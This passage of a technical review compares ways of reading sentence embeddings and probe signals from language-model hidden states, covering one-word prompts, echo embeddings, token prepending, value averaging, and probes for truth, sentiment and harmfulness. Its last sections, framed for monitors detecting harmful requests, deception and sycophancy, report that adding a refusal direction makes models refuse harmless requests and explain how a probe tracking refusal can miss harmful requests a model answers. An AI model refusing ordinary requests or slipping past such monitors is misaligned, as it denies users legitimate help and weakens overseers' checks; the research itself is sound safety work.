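The readout is the state at the final quotation mark, where the model has to predict a word that stands for the whole sentence. The state therefore has to point towards the output vectors of words that describe the sentence. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar states because similar words describe them.

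Jiang and colleagues give the example "A jockey riding a horse." With the template, the best-matching word is "Equestrian". Without "in one word", it is "The", because the model starts a longer explanation, which could begin with "The" for almost any sentence.

As a toy example, let t, e and c be unit vectors at right angles that stand for "The", riding and cooking. Suppose that without the limit, the jockey sentence has the state 10t + e and "A chef slicing an onion." has the state 10t + c. The cosine similarity of these states is 100/101, or 0.99. If the limit changes them to 2t + 5e and 2t + 5c, the similarity falls to 4/29, or 0.14. A second sentence about riding would still be close to the jockey sentence.

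The colon and the opening quotation mark are there to stop the model from predicting punctuation. Punctuation also mattered in an older version of the template for BERT, which fills in a masked word. When Jiang and colleagues removed the full stop after the mask, BERT's score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 73.44 to 33.89. They suggest that the full stop had limited the answer to one word.

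### Large gains for similarity, small gains for classifiers

Similarity tests use sentence pairs that people have rated. The score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines, multiplied by 100. The Llama 2 scores below come from *Token Prepending* (Fu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), and the Qwen3 scores are averages of results in *LLM-based Embeddings*.

| Readout | Llama-2-7B, seven datasets | Qwen3-8B, three datasets |
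|---|---|---|
| Last token, no prompt | 22.87 | 36.19 |
| Mean, no prompt | 47.06 | 43.12 (position-weighted) |
| PromptEOL | 70.03 | 69.54 |

The plain last token's score varies a lot between studies. With Llama-2-7B on the STS-B dataset, it was 15.94 in one of these papers and 45.72 in the other, possibly because the second added a task instruction. PromptEOL scored much higher in both.

The prompt helps classifiers much less than it helps sentence similarity. Jiang and colleagues also trained logistic regression on the vectors for seven classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews. With OPT-6.7B, an older model, the average accuracy was 89.61% with the mean and 91.34% with PromptEOL. On sentence similarity, the mean scored 51.00 and PromptEOL scored 72.10. A classifier can learn to ignore a component that all texts share, like 10t in the toy example, but that component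 still affects cosine similarity. A large gain on sentence similarity is therefore weak evidence that a one-word prompt would improve a probe.

### Refining the prompt

Several later methods change the wording or use more than one prompt:

- Jiang and colleagues put an example before the text, such as "The man is riding a horse." with the answer "Horseback-riding". This raised OPT-6.7B's similarity score from 72.10 to 79.08. They chose the example from 300 candidates by testing each one on rated sentence pairs, so the method does need some labelled data.
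- MetaEOL uses eight prompts for different tasks, which ChatGPT-4 helped to write, and combines the eight vectors.
- Pretended CoT, from *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024), starts the template with "After thinking step by step". The model doesn't actually write out any reasoning before the readout, hence "pretended".
- Knowledge Enhancement, from the same paper, tells the model to focus on the main subjects and actions.

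Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering*, found that even the Knowledge Enhancement prompt could leave "a" as the most probable next word. They therefore run a second prompt, which asks for the sentence's irrelevant information in one word. In an early layer, they take the mixture of value vectors at the last token under each prompt, v and v_irr, and replace v with

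v_new = (v − v_irr) · |v| / |v − v_irr|

The subtraction is meant to remove what the two prompts share, and the fraction restores the original length. The model then processes the first prompt as usual from that layer on.

The table shows average scores on the seven similarity datasets with Llama-2-7B. Fu and colleagues measured the running times.

| Method | Score | Time relative to PromptEOL |
|---|---|---|
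| PromptEOL | 70.03 | 1.00 |
| PromptEOL with contrastive prompting | 75.20 | not reported |
| MetaEOL | 75.96 | 8.17 |
| Pretended CoT | 76.86 | 1.18 |
| Knowledge Enhancement | 77.14 | 1.17 |

A few extra words thus did slightly better than eight prompts, with about a seventh of the computation. But across a wider set of 14 tasks that also includes search and clustering, MetaEOL scored 50.83 in *LLM-based Embeddings*, compared with 43.55 for PromptEOL.

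The gain of about 5 points from contrastive prompting may come partly from reading a different layer. Cheng and colleagues read layer 27 of 32, but the baseline of 70.03 appears to come from the final layer, since *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* reports the same number for that layer. Contrastive prompting added only 0.59 points to Pretended CoT and 0.26 to Knowledge Enhancement. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, it barely changed PromptEOL's average on three similarity datasets, from 76.3 to 76.1, but improved all three search scores.

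Researchers have also used the one-word prompt for tasks other than sentence similarity. *FrameEOL* (2025) uses it to group words by the kind of situation they describe, and *mEOL* (2026) applies it to images and vector graphics.

### Reading the vector as words

A vector can be turned back into words by comparing it with every token's output vector, as the model does when it predicts. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) did this in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* for eight embedding methods, including PromptEOL on two models. For the text "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the best-matching tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". The last two aren't in the question, so the vector encodes more than the question's words.

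PromptEOL prompts the model for this, but Nie and colleagues found the same pattern, even more clearly, in models with contrastive training. The plain vectors of the original models matched mostly words such as "and" and "the". The difference lay mainly along one direction, the first principal component, which accounts for the largest part of the vectors across many texts. After Nie and colleagues shifted the plain vectors of GPT-Neo along this direction, the best matches were meaningful words from the text. In the toy example, this removes most of t and leaves e. They note that this correction alone produces worse embeddings than contrastive training.

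An instruction can change which words the vector matches. Nie and colleagues tested this on LLM2Vec, a trained model, with three sentences about films. The first writer enjoyed a film last night, the second did not enjoy one last night, and the third had a great time watching one in the afternoon. Without an instruction, the vectors of the first two sentences matched words such as "movie" and had a cosine similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.718 for the two happy sentences. With an instruction to classify the emotion, the happy sentences matched "joy" and the unhappy one matched "sad". The happy sentences became the closer pair, with a similarity of 0.829, but the similarity of the first two fell only to 0.814, so topic must still have mattered a lot.

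Nie and colleagues also built a search method that keeps only a document's best-matching tokens and their scores. On four datasets, it retained about 80% of the full vectors' performance. On SciFact, LLM2Vec's score fell from 0.789 to 0.669, about the same as the 0.665 scored by BM25, a standard keyword search method. The vectors therefore contain useful information beyond a list of keywords.

### Sensitive wording and long documents

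Prompts that ask for nearly the same thing can give very different vectors. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* replaced "means in one word" with "can be summarized as", and the similarity score fell by 11.41 points, from 73.32. The disadvantage disappeared after fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues tested two other one-word prompts on Llama-2-7B:

| Prompt | Similarity score |
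|---|---|
| This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: " | 70.03 |
| Summarize sentence "[text]" in one word: | 65.52 |
| The representative word for sentence "[text]" is: | 53.86 |

The two weaker prompts end with a colon and no opening quotation mark, so the model may predict a quotation mark before the word. That could explain part of the difference, but Fu and colleagues didn't test it separately.

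The second weakness is that one word can rarely summarize a long document. A city budget report may have sections on schools, roads and pensions, and a search for any of these should find it, but a vector that points towards "Budget" may not help. In tests by Ding and colleagues with Mistral-7B, PromptEOL averaged 8.15 on seven search datasets, while the plain mean averaged 20.35. On the four long-document tasks, with up to 8,192 tokens, PromptEOL averaged 6.95 and the mean 26.38 with Mistral-7B. With Gemma2-9B, PromptEOL averaged 18.54 and the mean 34.55.

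### Repeating the text

Echo embeddings, a method by Springer and colleagues, still average token states, but they give early words access to information from later ones without removing the causal mask. The prompt contains the text twice, for example after "Rewrite the following paragraph:" and again after "The rewritten paragraph:", and the readout averages only the states of the second copy. In the second copy of "The soup was cold.", the state at "soup" can contain information about "cold" because the whole first copy comes before it.

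The plain mean had failed on GPT-4's sentences with similar openings and different endings, but echo embeddings handled both these and the sentences that differed at the start. Springer and colleagues then averaged only the states for the opening in the second copy. Although the openings were similar, these averages were usually closer for sentences whose endings also had similar meanings, so the early states contained information about the endings.

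Ding and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from this access to the first copy. The method scored 68.00 on four similarity tasks, but the score fell to 54.25 when they blocked attention from the second copy to the first. The text and the averaged positions were the same, so neither prompt wording nor input length can explain the gain. A control that masked what they call forward attention scored 67.89. They describe this as attention from the first copy to the second, which the causal mask already blocks, so it isn't clear what the control removed.

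The next table shows average scores by task type on the 56 datasets of MTEB, using an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. (The total also includes one summarisation dataset.)

| Task type | Plain mean | PromptEOL | Echo, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 64.87 | 73.84 | 72.01 |
| Clustering | 34.14 | 27.53 | 33.80 |
| Pair classification | 57.71 | 55.47 | 72.41 |
| Reranking | 43.60 | 48.44 | 47.56 |
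| Search | 18.26 | 13.18 | 20.82 |
| Sentence similarity | 57.07 | 67.14 | 73.74 |
| All datasets | 42.38 | 43.69 | 48.64 |

PromptEOL beats the plain mean only slightly overall because it does better on similarity and classification but worse on search and clustering. Echo embeddings had no large losses and were less sensitive to prompt wording. Every echo prompt that Springer and colleagues tested beat every prompt for the plain readouts.

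Repetition does not improve the last-token readout. The average was 31.55 with the last token of the second copy and 31.94 with the last token of a single copy. This is expected if the gain comes from better early states, since the last token of a single copy can already attend to the whole text.

The main drawback of repetition is that it takes more memory and time. It doubles the number of tokens, which makes a full table of attention scores four times as large. Ding and colleagues measured 4 times the memory and about 3 times the running time of the plain mean. For short sentences, Fu and colleagues measured only 1.67 times the running time of PromptEOL. Repetition doesn't always need more computation, because the text can be cut to half its length first. When Springer and colleagues did this, the MTEB average rose slightly, to 49.02. But cutting a text in half could remove the passage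 a search is meant to find.

Contrastive training removes most of the advantage of echo embeddings. After training, echo embeddings scored 64.68, compared with 63.98 for ordinary embeddings with a causal mask. In the trained echo model, the last-token readout was slightly better than the mean.

### Copying a summary to the front

Fu and colleagues' token prepending gives early words access to later context without repeating the text. They insert a placeholder token before the text in the PromptEOL template. Between layers, they overwrite the placeholder's state with the state at the final quotation mark. In the next layer, every word of the text can attend to this copy. Information about "cold" can thus reach the quotation mark in the first layer and then reach the earlier word "soup" in the second. The induction proof that rules out such a path doesn't apply here, because the copying moves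 information from a later position to an earlier one.

The method stops copying after about eight layers and reads the last token's state at layer 27. With Llama-2-7B, the similarity score rose from 70.03 to 77.19, while running time increased by only 4%. The method also made the choice of prompt less important. For example, it raised the score of the "representative word" prompt from 53.86 to 64.50.

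However, giving the early words later context may explain only a small part of the gain. When Fu and colleagues put the placeholder after the text, where none of the text's words can attend to it, the score was still 75.54, 1.65 points below the usual arrangement and 5.51 above the baseline. As with contrastive prompting, reading an intermediate layer instead of the final one could account for much of the rest. The gains over Pretended CoT and Knowledge Enhancement were 0.68 and 0.40 points.

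Removing the causal mask is a poor substitute for copying the input. When the words of the sentence could attend to one another in both directions, the score with Pretended CoT fell from 76.86 to 43.70. Copying keeps the attention pattern the model learned in training, which may be why it does less damage.

### One summary per sentence

A single copied state has to summarise the whole text, which becomes harder as the text gets longer. Ding and colleagues therefore give each sentence its own summary, a method they call hierarchical token prepending. They put one placeholder before each sentence and a matching set at the start of the text. Between layers, they copy the state at the end of each sentence to the placeholder before that sentence, then to the matching one at the start. Every word can then attend to a summary of every sentence. They use mean pooling for the readout because the last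 token's state would again have to summarise the whole text.

The table shows average search scores (NDCG@10) on seven datasets. It gives memory and time as multiples of what the plain mean uses, with ranges across the three models.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-1.5B | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.35 | 19.85 | 12.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Echo, mean | 21.11 | 20.34 | 13.74 | 4.00 | 2.85–3.45 |
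| Token prepending, PromptEOL | 7.84 | 27.41 | 10.37 | 1.01–1.05 | 1.02–1.18 |
| Token prepending, mean | 19.83 | 24.49 | 11.33 | 1.01–1.06 | 1.03–1.16 |
| Hierarchical, mean | 24.82 | 25.94 | 14.65 | 1.10–1.18 | 1.08–1.20 |

The hierarchical method beat the plain mean by 2 to 6 points and took at most 20% more time. Echo embeddings took far more time and gained at most 1.3 points. Token prepending with PromptEOL was the best method on Gemma2-9B but one of the worst on Mistral-7B, so results from one model don't reliably carry over to another. Ding and colleagues chose the layers for the prepending methods on separate search datasets, which may have given those methods an advantage over the plain mean.

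For documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the hierarchical method beat the plain mean by less, scoring 28.48 versus 26.38 on Mistral-7B and 35.72 versus 34.55 on Gemma2-9B. Echo embeddings scored below the plain mean on both models, with 15.42 on Gemma2-9B.

Sentence similarity showed the opposite pattern. On five datasets with Mistral-7B, the hierarchical method scored 53.64 and PromptEOL 67.89. Ding and colleagues point out that the texts in this task are usually single sentences. A set of sentence summaries therefore adds little, and a single descriptive word works well.

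Better access to later words may not be the only reason the hierarchical method helps. It raised the SciFact score of the trained model NV-Embed-v2 from 80.92 to 82.52, even though that model has no causal mask, so its early words can already attend to later ones. Echo embeddings lowered the same model's score to 74.08. The hierarchical method's summaries may make sentence-level information easier to use, but the experiment doesn't establish how.

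### Averaging values instead of hidden states

*LLM-based Embeddings*, presented at ICML 2026, changes what goes into the average. The method takes the value vectors v from the attention steps and averages them over all tokens and several layers (20 to 27 in Llama-2-7B):

h_value = average of v over all tokens and the chosen layers

Averaging a model's value vectors needs no added prompt and only one pass through the model. The paper argues that values suit this purpose because they carry a token's influence on the words that follow. In one experiment, the researchers split long texts in two and used the vectors to match each beginning with its ending. In the deeper layers, matching with averaged values was correct more often than matching with averaged hidden states.

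The next table shows averages over 14 tasks, including search, clustering, classification and sentence similarity.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, final layer | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Mean of hidden states, chosen layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Position-weighted mean, final layer | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| PromptEOL | 43.55 | 41.77 |
| Echo, mean | 46.54 | not reported |
| MetaEOL, eight prompts | 50.83 | 52.72 |
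| Mean of values | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Attention output at the last token, with a prompt | 54.98 | 56.84 |

The mean of values did especially well on search, averaging 42.1 on three datasets with Llama-2-7B, compared with 17.5 for PromptEOL. PromptEOL scored higher on sentence similarity, 76.3 to 66.8.

Normalisation may explain part of the advantage over hidden states. The model rescales each hidden state before computing its value vector, so a very large first state no longer dominates the average through its size alone. Consistent with this, the mean of Llama 2's hidden states scored only 0.26 on SciFact, while the position-weighted mean, which gives the first state almost no weight, scored 38.89. But the two readouts use different layers, which could also account for some of the difference. Averaging normalised hidden states would be a better test, but the paper's main comparison doesn't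 include it.

The last row of the table combines values with a one-word prompt. The attention output at the last token is already a weighted sum of value vectors. The best version prompts the model to forecast the following tokens in one word and reads out what the attention step adds to the last token's state. With Llama 2's attention weights, the weighted sum averaged 32.27 without a prompt and 51.98 with the PromptEOL template. Attention at the last token can therefore select useful information from the text, but it needs a prompt that makes that information relevant to the next word.

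In trained models, values sometimes do worse than hidden states. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B contrastively with each readout, averaged values beat averaged hidden states by 2.02 points on sentence similarity and 3.8 on reranking, but did slightly worse on clustering and classification. *LLM-based Embeddings* reports that in an 8-billion-parameter model trained using the final hidden state, values scored about 2 points lower than that state, although the value vector was only a quarter as long.

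## Which readout detects truth and sentiment better?

In the most direct comparison so far, the last-token readout detected truth slightly better, and the mean-pooled readout detected sentiment slightly better. The differences were at most 0.016 AUROC, and those for sentiment could be due to chance. Token position can matter much more when a text continues long after the word that makes it true or false.

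### Why truth probes read the end of a statement

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the hidden states of about 6,000 statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, it classified 71% of the statements correctly with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B. They used only the final word's hidden state and left the other words to future work, so their results don't show whether the final word works best.

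One reason to expect hidden states to contain information about truth is that it helps predict what comes next. A correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after "The Earth orbits the sun". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this effect in a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions. But this information is useful at every position after the statement, so its usefulness for prediction is no reason to favour one of those positions over another.

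Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the right position by experiment. They gave Llama-2-13B two statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and a request for its label. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and saved the hidden states from that run. Finally, they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the state at one position and layer with the matching state from the Toronto run. This method is called activation patching. After each replacement, they measured

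log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

A large increase means that the replaced state affects the model's answer. States at the city's name had a large effect, as did states at the end of the prompt, which already encode the answer. The other influential states were at the statement's last word and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these hold the statement's truth value, and trained their probes on the state at the closing punctuation. They preferred it to the last word, where states sometimes clustered by word. For example, all statements ending in "China" were close together, whether true or false.

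The full stop doesn't always play this role. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark saw the pattern for statements about cities but not for translations of Spanish words. They also prompted the model for a truth label in the patching experiment, which may have encouraged it to compute one, but applied the probes to statements without that prompt.

### Truth in the middle of a longer answer

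The end of the text is a worse place to read from if the answer comes earlier. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", "Hartford" determines whether the reply is correct, and many more tokens could follow it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) use the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the reply is correct, regardless of what follows.

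Orgad and colleagues had models answer questions freely, then trained linear probes to detect wrong answers from the state at a single position. The table shows AUROC for two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender bias in resolving pronouns (Winobias), and maths problems.

| Position | Mistral-7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
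|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probes did best on the exact answer token in all six cases, scoring up to 0.18 higher than on the last generated token. The signal weakened after the answer and partly recovered towards the end of the reply. On trivia with Mistral, even the end of the question worked better than the end of the reply. The model hasn't answered by then, so the probe can only estimate whether it is likely to answer correctly.

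Orgad and colleagues used a language model to extract the exact answer from each reply, which adds a step. Their main comparison also doesn't include a mean-pooled probe. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on their result and studies the key words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about that state's capital.

Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task worked on another only if the two required similar skills, such as recalling facts. The readout that detects truth better on one set of questions may therefore not do so on questions that require different skills.

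### Sentiment at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment also collects at punctuation in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families. Tigges and colleagues identified a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative words. States at commas, full stops and some nouns carried sentiment along this direction, although these tokens have no sentiment of their own. The researchers call this summarisation.

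To test whether the model uses the information at the commas, the researchers collected one-sentence film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and chance was 50%. They then removed each state's component along the sentiment direction, either at every token or only at the commas. The logit difference in the table is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the incorrect one.

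| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at all tokens | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Comma states replaced by the average comma state | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions removed at all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |

Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 38 of the 50 points of accuracy above chance (76%). Removing it only at the commas eliminated 18 points (36%), nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere, but measured by logit difference, the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect. Replacing the entire state at the commas did little more damage than removing that one direction, so most of the information the model used from the commas for this task lay along it.

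The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant phrases were further back in the text. In another test, it read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them feels about an invitation. When the stories continued directly after each phrase, swapping the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping it in the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

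These results suggest that a review contains several partial summaries, one after each clause. A mean-pooled readout includes all of them, while a last-token readout depends on attention to collect them. The tests show which states the model uses to answer a question about sentiment, but a probe may work best on different states.

### A direct comparison in three models

Sadeghi and Becker compared readouts for truth and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truth, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with several true and false reference answers each. Each text consisted of a question and one answer, and the probe classified the answer as true or false. They kept all the answers to a question together when splitting the data, so they never tested a probe on a question it had been trained on. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive.

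The mean-pooled readout covered only the answer for TruthfulQA and the whole review text for Yelp, up to the 120-word limit. For each readout, Sadeghi and Becker computed directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

and scaled them to length 1. Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, w points along the difference of means. A smaller λ gives less weight to noisy directions. In the earlier toy example, the difference of means was (1, 2) and the variances were 1 and 16. Setting λ to the average variance, 8.5, gives a direction of about (1, 0.78), which lies between the plain difference and the fully adjusted direction (1, 0.125).

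They chose the best λ for each readout on one set of held-out texts and compared the readouts on another. The table shows the last-token readout's AUROC and how much the other two differ from it, with 95% intervals for the mean. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Property | Model | Last token | Change with mean | Change with max |
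|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016* (−0.026 to −0.007) | −0.051* |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 (−0.015 to +0.001) | −0.092* |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013* (−0.023 to −0.005) | −0.101* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 (−0.001 to +0.015) | −0.043* |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 (+0.003 to +0.029) | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 (+0.001 to +0.019) | −0.054* |

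The correction for multiple comparisons matters for sentiment because the intervals for Qwen and Gemma lie just above zero. Sadeghi and Becker made 18 comparisons, and a few could look significant by chance. Mean pooling scored higher in all three models, which makes a real advantage more plausible, but the models were tested on the same reviews, so these aren't three independent tests.

Small differences in AUROC can still matter when the scores are this close to 1. For truth in Llama, the last-token readout misranked 4.3% of pairs and the mean-pooled readout misranked 5.9%, over a third more. For sentiment in Gemma, the mean-pooled readout misranked 0.9% of pairs, half the last-token readout's 1.8%.

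The choice of direction had a much larger effect than the choice between the last token and the mean. With the best λ, the last-token readout reached 0.96 to 0.98 in the main experiments. With the plain difference of means, it reached only 0.60 to 0.89, and in Gemma it was close to chance for both properties. Comparing readouts using a difference of means could therefore give quite different results.

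The comparison also used only one layer per model. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths to check this choice, but only with the last-token readout, so the mean-pooled readout might have done better at another layer.

### Training at one position and scoring at others

Max pooling did worst in all six cases, but the test put it at a disadvantage. It took the highest score across tokens, using a direction estimated only at the last token. Nothing in the training ensures that this direction gives sensible scores at other tokens.

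Suppose the direction scores true statements about 1 and false ones about −1 at the full stop, but scores the word "the" 5 in every statement. The highest score is 5 for any statement that contains "the", so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The last state still separates the classes, and training on all positions could have produced a direction that gives "the" a score near 0.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that probes trained on the last token gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of", when the statement could still turn out true or false.

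Sadeghi and Becker also combined max scoring with directions estimated from averaged states, and this never beat the last token. But max scoring applies those directions to single states, which are noisier than averages, so training and scoring still didn't match. The mean-pooled readout avoided this mismatch because it had its own direction. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction trained on single tokens from all positions. Their results are a good reason not to apply a last-token probe to other tokens, but they don't show how well max pooling works with a probe trained for it.

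Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a method that trains on all tokens. It selects the tokens in true statements that best distinguish those statements from the rest, then trains a classifier on single tokens, with the selected ones as positive examples. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method and takes the highest token score as the statement's score, so training and scoring cover the same positions. In that study, however, only the last two tokens of a statement can be positive examples, so training still relies on the assumption that truth appears at the end, even though the probe can read any token.

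### Is truth settled late and sentiment spread out?

Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt sentiment detection because sentiment is spread over the whole review. By the same reasoning, averaging hurts truth detection if only a few tokens carry the signal. They did not test this explanation, but other results allow a partial check.

For simple statements, the causal mask explains why the last token detects truth better than the average. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad split "The city of Riga is in Latvia." before its last word. The hidden states before the split are the same whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Ecuador", so they can't reflect whether the statement is true. If each word is one token, only the last two of the eight states, at "Latvia" and the period, can. Under the simple noise model with independent noise, the average needs at least √8, or about 2.8, such states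 to match the last token.

A TruthfulQA answer can be false from its first word, as when "What is the capital of Australia?" is answered with "Sydney is the capital". All later states can then reflect the error. Averaging over only the answer also helps, because the question's states are identical for its true and false answers. These two points could explain why the mean did only slightly worse than the last token. An average over the question and answer together might have done worse.

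The results of Orgad and colleagues support the idea that information about truth is concentrated at a specific position in the text, but not always at the end. When the reply continued after the answer, the last token did worse than the answer token in every case in the table. The last-token readout may have done well on TruthfulQA because each text ended with the answer.

Averaging should help sentiment detection more on longer reviews, and Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*. They compared the last-token readout with five others in three instruction-tuned Llama models. The alternatives included the mean, the maximum, and a combination of the mean, maximum and minimum. The table shows the best alternative's accuracy gain over the last token, in percentage points.

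| Dataset | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, longer film reviews | +3.9 | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| SST-2, short film reviews | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short film reviews | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Emotion, six classes such as joy and anger | +10.5 | +12.8 | +18.0 |

The longest IMDB reviews were more than twice as long as the longest texts in the other datasets. On IMDB, the mean was the best readout, or within 0.1 points of the best, in all three models. Each result is the best across many layers and twelve types of classifier, so the small gains on short reviews are less certain.

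These gains seem larger than those of Sadeghi and Becker, but the two studies use different measures. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, an increase from 0.968 to 0.983 AUROC corresponds to about 2.8 points of accuracy at the best threshold. The gains for Llama and Gemma correspond to about 1.4 and 2.2 points. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on longer reviews.

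The emotion results suggest another difference between sentiment and truth. Although the texts are short, the last token did far worse than the best alternative. In all three models, a combination of the mean, maximum and minimum from one of the first two layers was the best readout or tied for best. States in these layers are still close to the embeddings of single words, so the probe may mainly be detecting words such as "angry" or "afraid". Detecting single words doesn't work for truth, because "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Fifty-four is larger than sixty-one" contain the same words.

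Sentiment is spread unevenly over a review. Tigges and colleagues found that it gathers at commas and full stops, though a long review has many of these. The last token still misses little of it, since its readout reached an AUROC of at least 0.968 on Yelp in all three models. If the mean has a real advantage on Yelp, it probably comes from cancelling noise and not from information that the last state lacks.

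The Yelp reviews can also be much longer than the TruthfulQA answers, so averaging over their tokens can cancel more noise. Cutting reviews off after 120 words may also have harmed the last-token readout, because a state in the middle of a sentence may mostly reflect the next word. Either difference could produce the same pattern even if truth and sentiment were equally spread out. Comparing reviews cut at the end of a sentence with reviews cut in the middle would test the second explanation. Adding neutral text after true and false answers would show how quickly the last token loses its advantage.

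## Which readout detects harmful requests, high stakes, deception and sycophancy better?

On test data that differed from the training data, mean pooling detected high stakes better, the last token detected sycophancy better, and results for deception were mixed. For harmful requests, the choice of last token matters, because the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template can reflect different properties.

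### Harmfulness and refusal at two last tokens

The last token of a user's request and the last template token after it can both attend to the whole request, so the causal mask can't explain a difference between them.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the hidden states at these two positions in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They suspected that the template tokens contribute to refusal because the models refused far fewer harmful requests without them.

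Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To distinguish these, Zhao and colleagues grouped the states of refused harmful requests and those of answered harmless requests. They then checked which group was closer to the states of harmful requests that the model had answered, and which was closer to those of harmless requests that it had refused.

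| Request | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

States therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and a few tokens just before them. The request's last token was the only position where the states for both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

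Another possible explanation for the right-hand column is that the template's last token also encodes harmfulness and the model misjudged these requests. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added directions to the hidden states and observed how the answers changed. They computed the harmfulness direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token, and took the refusal direction from the template's last token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests.

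The two directions had different effects when the prompt asked whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is weak evidence by itself because "No" is both the correct answer and a common word in refusals.

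The same test is more informative with harmful requests. The model normally answers "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If that direction made a request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words that express refusal. It is less clear whether the direction also represents a decision to decline, since the test counts any "No" as a refusal.

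In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. Two random directions with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the two directions are weakly related. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model, where the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores were normally distributed. The change that accompanies refusal was much larger in later layers. The choice of layer can therefore also affect whether a probe detects harmfulness or refusal.

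A probe can appear to detect harmfulness when it only detects refusal. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, a probe at the end of the template that detects refusal perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of 0.925 for harmfulness. Yet it would miss every harmful request that the model is about to answer, the ones a monitor most needs to catch. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe separately on answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones.

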